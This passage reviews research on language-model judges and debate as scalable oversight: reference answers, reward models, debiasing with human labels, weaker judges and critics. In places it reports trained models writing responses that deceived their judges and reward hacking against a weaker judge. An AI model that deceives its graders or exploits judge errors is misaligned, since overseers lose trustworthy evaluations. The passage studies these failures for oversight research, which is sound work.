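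The same uncertainty affects methods that use a stronger model to choose among a weaker model's answers. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small models answer each mathematics question four times. When the answers differed, a judge examined one solution for each distinct answer and could overrule the majority. On three sets of questions, gpt-oss-120b as the judge raised accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points over a majority vote, while small models judging their own answers with the same instructions lowered it by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points. On the easiest set, gpt-oss-120b approved right answers at 47.5 times the rate of wrong ones, compared with 1.6 times for the small models.

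Agrawal and colleagues describe their method as selection without re-solving because the small model never tries the question again, but the judge could still solve it. Half the questions were altered versions of the originals, and the researchers had kept only those that gpt-oss-120b answered correctly by itself. The judge still helped on the original questions, by 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points, but the researchers acknowledge that they never measured how many of these it could solve alone.

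Without that baseline, it is unclear whether the small models' answers helped the judge. The judge can only choose from those answers, and on the hardest set at least one of the four was right for just 41.8% of the questions. If gpt-oss-120b can solve more than that alone, a developer would get better results by giving it the questions directly.

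## Reference answers, reward models and training on a judge's verdicts

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, so it doesn't have to solve the question. Someone who has never studied chemistry can't work out how much salt a reaction produces, but can see that "about 12 g" matches a key that reads "12.1 grams". *VerifyBench* (2025), a test of judges that receive references, uses a prompt that instructs the judge to compare final results and not to verify the answer itself. If the judge follows this instruction, the accuracy of the reference replaces the judge's competence in the hidden-solver formula.

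### Grading with an answer key

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reference answer helps. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions. Forty of the questions were on mathematics and reasoning and came from MT-Bench, a chatbot test. The other 160 were new questions on business and finance, each of which took experts about an hour to create. Three analysts labelled every response with access to an expert-checked reference answer.

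MT-Bench already had references written by GPT-4, but 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, when it is 3. A judge that followed this reference would mark every correct answer to that question wrong.

The researchers had models grade the responses with no reference, with a reference the judge wrote itself, and with a human-written one. They then separated the questions that the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. Agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect, was:

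| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

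Without a reference, three of these four judges agreed with people much less on questions the judges had got wrong than on those they had got right. The fourth, Yi, graded poorly on both. Human references removed most or all of the difference, while the judges' own references helped little on questions they couldn't answer.

GPT-4o's overall agreement without a reference was 0.48, higher than its agreement on either group of questions. This can happen if right responses are more common on the questions GPT-4o can answer, because a judge then gains agreement by marking more responses correct on those questions. The overall figure overstates how well GPT-4o graded responses to the questions it couldn't answer.

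A better reference can also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46% of the business and finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. Yet Qwen with high-quality references agreed with people more than GPT-4o did with machine-written ones. However, the analysts also saw the human-written references, so an error in one could mislead both the analysts and the judge. Experts had checked each of the new references at least twice, so such errors were probably rare.

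Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, avoided human labels by computing the answers. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of cells made in a certain way, and calculated the answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B then answered the questions, and 20.4% of their 4,530 answers were right. Three judges graded them, with these results in per cent:

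| Judge | Accuracy reported with reference | Accuracy reported without | Wrong answers accepted without | Right answers rejected without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.1 | 23.0 | 11.1 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.2 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 22.4 |

Without reference answers, the two small judges estimated the systems' accuracy at more than twice its true value. Both ranked the worst of the six systems first. That system, Qwen3-14B answering from memory, was right only 4.2% of the time, which is close to a checker-alone baseline for the Qwen3-14B judge.

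That judge, however, was apparently accepting whatever looked plausible rather than comparing each answer with its own solution. Had it made that comparison, it would have rejected nearly all the right answers, but it accepted 59% of them. Its verdicts correspond to an AUC of 0.57, not far above the 0.52 that the hidden-solver formula gives for a competence of 4.2%. Low competence therefore went with poor grading, even though the judge wasn't grading as the formula assumes.

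A grader can estimate overall accuracy well and still misgrade many answers. When Claude Opus 5.5 received the passages and database queries that each system had used, but no reference answer, it judged 20.8% of the answers correct, almost exactly the true figure. Yet it had rejected 33.2% of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. These errors nearly cancelled out because wrong answers were about four times as common as right ones.

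The passages helped little with grading because eight excerpts can't establish a median over hundreds of papers. The database queries helped more. When Claude could see the queries, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers from the one system that used them, down from 46.6%. For example, it noticed when a query calculated a mean instead of a median, an error a judge can catch without knowing the right answer.

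### Judges that overrule the key

A judge can also ignore the reference. Lee and colleagues replaced true references with false ones and told judges to grade by the false ones. On science questions, where each false reference was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges' most common mistake was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference.

GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help, since Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 49.3% without reasoning and to 85.2% with it. More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem, so a prompt like the one in VerifyBench may not be enough for weaker judges.

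*Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o, using only 50 examples. It suggests that stronger models may be worse, based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tests. Lee and colleagues' result for GPT-5 is more direct evidence and suggests the opposite.

In normal grading the reference is usually true, so the more important conflict is between a true reference and a mistaken judge. Lee and colleagues also took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The judge graded about as accurately with this reference as with the true one. A true reference that contradicts the judge's own answer therefore seems to do little harm, which fits the large gains that Krumdick and colleagues found. Judges may be less confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones.

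### How many human labels a judge can save

Human references and labels are expensive, so developers would like to collect a few and leave the rest of the grading to a judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) calculates how much this can save when the goal is to measure a model's accuracy.

Ranking models by a judge's uncorrected verdicts can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and grades other models by whether they agree with it. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. A agrees with the judge on 95 questions and B on only 85, so the judge ranks A first, although B got 95 questions right and A got 85.

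Debiasing methods correct for this with a small sample that people have labelled. Suppose the judge passes 80% of a very large set of answers. Of the 1,000 answers that people also label, the judge passes 78% and people pass 85%. The judge is 7 points too strict on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 87%. This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but the small sample makes it imprecise.

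Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited verdicts and the best weighting of the two sources, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (1 − ρ²) × variance with the human labels alone

Using the verdicts is therefore equivalent to having 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better using only the verdicts and labels, without modelling how they depend on the questions' content.

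They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model. The multiplier is then at most 2, so debiasing saves at most half the human labels.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 times. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, and its 10 mistakes are rejections of right ones. It then rejects 20 answers, half of them wrong, and only people can tell which half. In this case ρ² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8, so a researcher with the judge's verdicts and 556 human labels can estimate the model's error rate as precisely as with 1,000 human labels alone. As the model and the judge approach perfect accuracy, the multiplier approaches 2.

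That is the most favourable arrangement of the judge's mistakes. A judge that passed all 100 answers would also be right 90 times but would save no labels. In cases like that of models A and B, where the model is right on every yes-or-no question the judge gets right, the multiplier can't exceed 1.125.

The theorem compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, which can be higher than the judge's accuracy at answering the questions. When a question has many possible answers, the judge and the model can both be wrong in different ways. Their answers then disagree, and the judge correctly fails the model. If the model answers 80% of free-text questions correctly and the judge re-solves them with independent mistakes, more than 80% of the judge's verdicts are right once it answers more than 75% of the questions correctly. A judge slightly weaker than the model can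 therefore escape the limit, but not by much. In a more general version of the theorem, the multiplier reaches 4 only if the judge makes half as many mistakes in grading as the model makes in answering.

Dorner and colleagues also estimated the multiplier on MMLU, where the judge's own answers to the exam questions served as the answer key. It was below 2, often far below, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit applies only to tasks that are about as hard to judge as to perform. It also concerns a model's average accuracy, so a judge that saves few labels may still be useful for finding individual errors.

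### Do reward models solve the problem?

When developers use a judge to train a model, they often have no human label or reference for each new answer. A learned reward model usually returns a score without writing anything first, so any solving must happen within its activations. It could instead recognise features that good solutions tend to share. A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before its verdict, which gives it more room to solve the problem and compare its answer with the model's.

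Some evidence suggests that learned reward models don't solve the problem themselves when they score a solution. Xu and colleagues used one to choose the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems. This raised average accuracy over four test sets from 64.4% to 66.5%, and to 66.1% when the reward model couldn't see the question. Both gains are small, and a solution often reveals much of the question, so this doesn't rule out re-solving. The scores changed the most when the researchers kept the question but deleted everything in the solution except the final answer. That is harder to reconcile with re-solving, because a reward model that had solved the problem would have needed only the final answer.

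Reasoning judges depend more clearly on their ability to solve the problem. In *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), several such judges evaluated pairs of responses to problems with known answers and also solved the problems themselves. The better solvers were better judges. When the researchers put the true answer in the prompt, all the judges reached about 95% accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed only what the judge knew. It shows that knowing the answer is enough to judge well, although there may be other ways to do so.

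But the judges also picked the wrong response on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 10 to a problem about a graph. As a judge, it then picked a response that answered 4 and criticised the one that answered 10. A judge that always compared responses with its own solution wouldn't do this. Some of these failures may occur because a model that solves a problem once can fail the next time.

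Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each problem before judging it, with half the reward for the solution and half for the verdict. The share of solvable problems it misjudged fell from 37.3% to 21.1%, compared with 30.4% when they rewarded only the verdict. Its accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong response rose from 56.7% to 65.5%, where guessing would score 50%.

The training makes the judge more accurate by making it re-solve problems more consistently. This helps a developer whose problems are within the judge's ability. But the higher score would be a misleading guide to the judge's accuracy on harder problems, because the method helps only when the judge's own solution is good enough to rely on.

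### When the judge's verdicts drive the training

A judge that scores a fixed set of answers accurately may still be a poor source of reward, because training changes the answers it has to score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate the scores of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Judges that reasoned agreed with it only slightly more than judges that didn't, but the difference was much larger when the judges were used to train models. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges earned ever higher rewards from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell.

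Models trained with the reasoning judges got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b by learning to write responses that deceived it and other judges. Many of the tasks, such as creative writing, had no single right answer for a judge to work out. A judge can therefore fail as a source of reward for reasons unrelated to its ability to solve problems.

Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment on questions that do have right answers. As in their main study, a program repeatedly rewrote Claude Haiku's instructions while its weights stayed fixed. This time a judge's scores decided whether to keep each rewrite. For comparison, they also ran the process with true answers deciding and with random decisions. A judge passed their screen if its within-question AUC was reliably above 0.5. The results, averaged over three runs for factual questions and two for mathematics, were:

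| Task | What decided | Within-question AUC | Harmful rewrites accepted | Helpful rewrites rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | True answers | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.908 |
| Factual questions | Judge that passed | 0.735 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.825 |
| Factual questions | Judge that failed | 0.620 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.842 |
| Factual questions | Random | – | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
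| Mathematics | True answers | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.363 |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.425 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.238 |
| Mathematics | Random | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.350 |

The judge that passed the screen never accepted a harmful rewrite, while the two that failed had false-accept rates of 0.33 and 0.50. This is encouraging, but two or three runs are too few to estimate such rates well. The passing judge also rejected so many helpful rewrites that its final accuracy was lower on average than that of a failing judge or random decisions, although the accuracies of its runs overlapped with those of the random runs.

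In mathematics, both runs with the judge ended below both runs with random decisions. If the judge made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in six. A judge with an AUC below 0.5 could plausibly produce this result by steering the process towards wrong answers.

The experiment doesn't directly test whether the judge's ability to solve the questions predicts safe training. The screen used the judge's measured AUC, which requires true answers. On free-text questions, the theoretical competence threshold is close to zero, so almost any judge would exceed it, including the one that failed here. To use this screen, a developer needs labelled questions similar to those in training.

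### Choosing among a weaker model's answers

A judge can also improve results without training, by choosing among several answers from another model. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, small models answered each mathematics question four times, and gpt-oss-120b could overrule the majority answer when the answers differed.

A judge's verdict should overrule the vote only if it is stronger evidence. On a development set, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. The odds are about 3.5 to 1 in favour of the three-vote answer and 9 to 1 against the one-vote answer. To overrule a 3–1 vote, a judge therefore has to be about 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. On school mathematics, gpt-oss-120b's ratio of 47.5 is high enough. The small models' ratio of 1.6 is too low, which explains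 why judging their own answers lowered their accuracy.

Agrawal and colleagues designed a structured procedure in which the judge quotes the facts each solution relies on and checks them one by one, but letting gpt-oss-120b reason freely worked better on all three sets of questions. The gain evidently came from the judge's ability rather than the procedure, which makes it more important to know how many questions the judge could answer alone.

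They acknowledge that they didn't measure this, but their altered versions of the questions give a good indication. They kept a version only if gpt-oss-120b and another model each reached the expected answer alone, and tried again if it failed. The share of questions whose first altered version passed is therefore a minimum for how often gpt-oss-120b solved such versions unaided. The last column below gives that share, and the other columns give accuracy on the original questions, all in per cent:

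| Questions | Majority vote | gpt-oss-120b chooses freely | Best possible choice | First altered versions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.6 | 95.1 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 86.4 |
| JEEBench (entrance exams) | 23.6 | 36.8 | 41.5 | 77.5 |

On the two harder sets, gpt-oss-120b solved far more of the altered questions than a perfect choice among the small models' answers would get right on the originals. The altered questions were about as hard for the small models as the originals, so gpt-oss-120b would probably do far better by answering the originals itself than by choosing among the small models' answers. On GSM8K, the minimum is too close to the other figures to show whether the same is true.

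The judge's behaviour on JEEBench also suggests that it re-solves the problems. When the four answers differed, it rejected them all 68.4% of the time, and when it chose one, it was right 98.1% of the time. A judge that only looked for visible slips would probably approve more plausible wrong answers.

Running gpt-oss-120b alone on the original questions would help a developer decide whether to use the small models at all. If it scored 80% on JEEBench, having it choose among their answers would waste most of its ability, but if it scored 30%, their answers would be adding about 7 points. The decision also depends on computation, because the method calls gpt-oss-120b only when the small models disagree. They disagreed on 25.9% of GSM8K questions, so the method could save a lot of computation there, but they disagreed on 89.9% of JEEBench questions, where the saving would be smaller.

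Researchers would also need the judge's results for each question to tell whether it can choose well when it can't solve the question itself. If it still picked the right answer on many of the questions it got wrong alone, it would be getting useful information from the small models' solutions. If almost all its correct choices were on questions it could solve alone, the experiment would give little reason to expect good choices from a judge that is weaker than the models it oversees.

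## Debate judges who could answer without the debate

When a strong judge chooses among weaker models' answers, it may pick the ones it would have given itself. Debate, by contrast, is meant for judges weaker than the models they oversee. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems. Two systems argue over a question, a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

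### Why a capable judge needs no debate

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one system gives it an answer with evidence to check, it can handle the class NP, which is probably larger. If two systems debate for enough turns and both play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than P.

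One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. About 100 splits would be enough for the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, which no computer could test one by one.

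A judge who could count the primes unaided would answer 168 whatever Alice and Bob did. In theory, then, debate helps only with questions the judge could not decide alone. Researchers studying debate therefore have to limit the judge, and they have done this by hiding information from it or by using a weaker model.

### Hidden pixels and hidden passages

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small image classifier, and they couldn't misreport a pixel. The researchers had trained the classifier to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The results were:

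| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With no pixels, the judge could only guess among ten digits. Random pixels are a more useful baseline because the judge sees as many pixels as in a debate, and only the way they are chosen differs. The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% therefore comes from the debaters' choice of pixels. The last column is a demanding test because the honest side won only if it defeated all nine possible lies about an image.

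A shortage of pixels, like a hidden document in a sandwiching experiment, limits what the judge can see, not how well it can reason. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". They had little choice in 2018, when AI systems were worse than people at most tasks.

Later experiments hid a text instead of an image. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used for sandwiching. The human debaters, many of them from a university debating team, could read the story. The human judge saw only their arguments and short quotes that the software verified as genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, where the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one of the two answers. They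 assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The study had no separate condition in which judges answered without help, but before anyone argued, the judges stated how likely they thought each answer was. In 91% of debates, they gave both answers a probability between 45% and 55%. Their checker-alone baseline was therefore close to 50%, so debate raised accuracy by about 34 points and consultancy by about 24. The stories were fictional, so the judges' general knowledge can't explain these gains.

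It is harder to ensure that a judge hasn't already seen the story when the judge is a language model. The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warn that a model might have memorized them during training. A direct QA baseline is therefore still needed even when the passage is hidden from the model.

The debaters' skill also affected the result. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, judges scored 78% after debates and 80% after consultancies. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Debate may offer little advantage over consultancy when the consultant is bad at arguing for wrong answers.

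*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question, with two direct QA baselines. A "naive" judge saw only the question, and an "expert" judge also saw the passage. Debate beat the naive baseline. But in their 2024 study of weak judges, Kenton and colleagues note that quotes alone apparently helped the judge more than quotes with arguments. If so, the debate gave the judge useful information, but most of the benefit came from a good search of the text.

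### Weaker models as judges

When Kenton and colleagues compared gaps in information with gaps in ability, they used nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four language models as judges. The models are now old, so the pattern is more interesting than the scores. Compared with direct QA without the article, debate had these effects:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same information for everyone |
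|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Judges, even weak ones, did best when they could read the article themselves. For tasks where judges and debaters had the same information, Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 had no disadvantage for the debaters to offset. Debate may therefore work best for judges of intermediate ability, but a single significant result is weak evidence for this.

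A weaker model is a better stand-in for a person overseeing a very capable AI system, because the gap includes reasoning as well as information. But this gap is harder to control. Hiding a passage puts nearly every question beyond the judge, whereas a weaker model can still answer many questions and fails on the rest for various reasons, some of which may also stop it from following a debate. The researchers read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and blamed the judge's faulty logic for 11 of them. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use that information.

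In another experiment, the researchers asked judges to reason in writing before their verdict, and accuracy fell or stayed about the same. They suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. They didn't test this directly, but if they are right, solving the question itself can make a weak judge worse at using a debate.

### Why beating consultancy is not beating direct QA

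Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who already knows a good deal can easily do worse with such a consultant than alone.

Suppose a judge has a competence of c on two-option questions. Whenever the consultant argues against the judge's own answer, the judge gives way with probability x. If the consultant is arguing for the right answer, the judge's accuracy is c + (1 − c)x. If the consultant is arguing for the wrong one, it is c(1 − x). Each happens half the time, so on average

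accuracy = c − x(c − ½)

A judge with a competence of 0.8 who defers to the consultant half the time would score 65%. If debate raised the same judge's score to 75%, it would beat consultancy by 10 points, but the judge would still score 5 points lower than with no help.

The formula assumes that good and bad arguments are equally persuasive. For a judge with a competence of one half, it predicts 50% accuracy however often the judge is persuaded. The judges in the hidden-passage experiment started at about 50% and reached 74% with a consultant, so they could evidently tell some good arguments from bad ones. Consultancy was a stronger baseline there than it would be for a judge who already knew most of the answers.

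Kenton and colleagues also studied consultants who chose their own side. On text questions without a hidden article, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge could score 84% by always agreeing. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When a debater chose its side and faced an opponent, judges caught many more of its wrong choices but accepted fewer of its right ones. Average accuracy can hide this difference because a consultant that is usually right gives the judge few chances to catch an error.

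### When a critic helps

In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, a model argues for its own solution and a critic may agree or disagree, so neither has to argue for an answer it considers wrong. Their version of consultancy leaves out the critic. They measured the judges' macro-F1, the average of one score for right solutions and one for wrong solutions. The score for wrong solutions combines the share of them that the judge marks as wrong and the share of its "wrong" verdicts that are correct. The score for right solutions is calculated the same way. A judge that passes everything gets zero for wrong solutions, even if they are rare.

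They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract visual puzzles:

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
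| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, so the gains ranged from about 7 to 16 points. The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7.3 to 10.0 points. They rejected right solutions about as often as before.

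The judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't explain which pairs benefited from debate. Qwen3.5-35B solved more of them alone than any other judge and still gained from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved fewer and gained nothing. The gap between the critic and the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones was a better guide. For this comparison, the judge saw the solution but no arguments, so its score is the study's closest equivalent to a checker-alone baseline. The critic was better than the judge in all three pairs that benefited, slightly worse in the gpt-oss pair, and only 0.7 points better in the pair with Qwen3-4B.

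The judge also had to check the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had verified the solution itself. In the three pairs that benefited, judges did so in 91% to 100% of the reviewed debates. In the other two pairs, they did so in 61% to 82% of the reviewed transcripts without a critic and 16% to 53% with one. Those judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

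Elasky and colleagues hypothesize, based on only five pairs, that debate needs both a better critic and a judge that checks. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The measure of checking is also ambiguous, because one sign of verification was the judge working through the problem itself, which a judge re-solving the problem would also do.

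The Gemini pair gives the best reason to think the judge used the critic's argument. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, so its own solutions can't account for much of the gain. The critic could point to an example grid that the proposed rule didn't fit, and checking one grid is far easier than finding the rule.

These results don't show whether the judge would notice a dishonest critic. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's. A judge that copied the critic's verdicts would score the same as the critic, so a developer who trusted the critic could get about the same accuracy without a judge. A judge is needed when the critic might mislead, and this experiment gave the critics no reward for doing so.

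Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening message. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. For checking a fixed set of answers, one critique can therefore replace a full debate with less compute.

### Corrected errors and abandoned right answers

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded each judge's answer just before the debate, so their results show whether a judge who switched had corrected an error or abandoned a right answer. The judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

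People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among the language models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = .068). These p-values include a correction for the number of tests, so the evidence that debate harmed Claude falls short of the usual threshold. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of changed answers:

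| Judge and protocol | Right before | Right after | Errors corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.30% | 57.61% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| People, consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.38% | 76.56% | 7 of 30 | 22 of 162 |

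People and Claude Sonnet 4 each abandoned about 10.5% of their right answers after a debate. People corrected 35% of their errors and Claude 18%, but people also had many more errors to correct. The contrast in the paper's title therefore partly reflects each judge's accuracy before the debate.

If a judge corrects a share r of its errors and abandons a share a of its right answers, debate raises its accuracy only when

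competence < r / (r + a)

The threshold is 77% for people, 63% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 97% for GPT-5.2. If Claude had responded to debates in the same way but started at 41.3%, its accuracy would have risen by about 6 points. If people had started at 85%, their accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points. These figures are rough, because Claude's correction rate comes from only 28 errors and a knowledgeable judge's errors may be harder to correct. But they show why a drop in a strong judge's accuracy doesn't prove that debate would harm a weak one.

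The result for human judges is encouraging, but their accuracy started low. Carro and colleagues balanced the sample so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Those judges' accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still worse than guessing. Across both groups, 53 of 92 final answers were right, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

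The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain. People who read a debate finished about 9 points ahead of those who questioned a consultant, but with groups of 92 and 80, the standard error of that difference is nearly 8 points. The numbers of changed answers are more informative. After a consultancy, people were about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Their confidence was therefore a misleading measure of whether consultancy had helped them.

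The language models had little room to improve because they probably knew many of the facts from training. To create more errors, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to answer as someone with a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then began at 13.1% and fell to 8.1% after the debate, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers had told the judges both to answer from the assigned view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, and they acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model balanced those instructions. A model playing a mistaken person may also still have the knowledge it is pretending to lack, so a false belief in the prompt is a poor substitute for a real limit on the judge's knowledge.

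Small open models had a simpler problem, which was that their answers depended on the order of the arguments. Without any assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Averaging over both orders makes the comparison fair, but a judge that depends this much on order isn't weighing the arguments well.

### Rewarding honest debaters

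A training method needs accurate verdicts, but it also needs to reward debaters more for honesty than for dishonesty, because they learn from their rewards. Ranking judges by the strength of this incentive can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy.

Suppose one judge always assigns a probability of 0.6 to the honest debater and 0.4 to the liar, and each debater's reward equals the probability it is assigned. This judge is 100% accurate, but the honest debater's reward is only 0.2 higher than the liar's. Another judge assigns the honest debater 0.99 in 80% of debates and 0.01 in the rest. It is only 80% accurate, but the honest debater's reward is on average 0.59 higher than the liar's. A developer who wanted correct verdicts would choose the first judge, but the second gives debaters a stronger average incentive to be honest.

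Kenton and colleagues measured something close to this incentive by giving each debater two Elo ratings, one for arguing the right answer and one for arguing the wrong one. Every model had a higher rating for arguing the right answer. On tasks without a hidden article, this advantage did not clearly grow as the debaters became more persuasive.

The judge's own knowledge can also distort measurements of the honest debater's advantage. A judge that ignored every argument would still reward the honest debater whenever it already knew the answer. On questions where it held a false belief, it would reward whoever repeated that belief. Researchers could check for this by calculating the advantage separately for questions the judge answers incorrectly without a debate. If the advantage disappeared on those questions, the debaters would be learning to agree with the judge.

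In a later Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards based on the verdicts of a weaker, fixed judge. Such training risks reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell. When a critic trained alongside the model, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was about 2 points higher, and it largely kept that accuracy as training continued.

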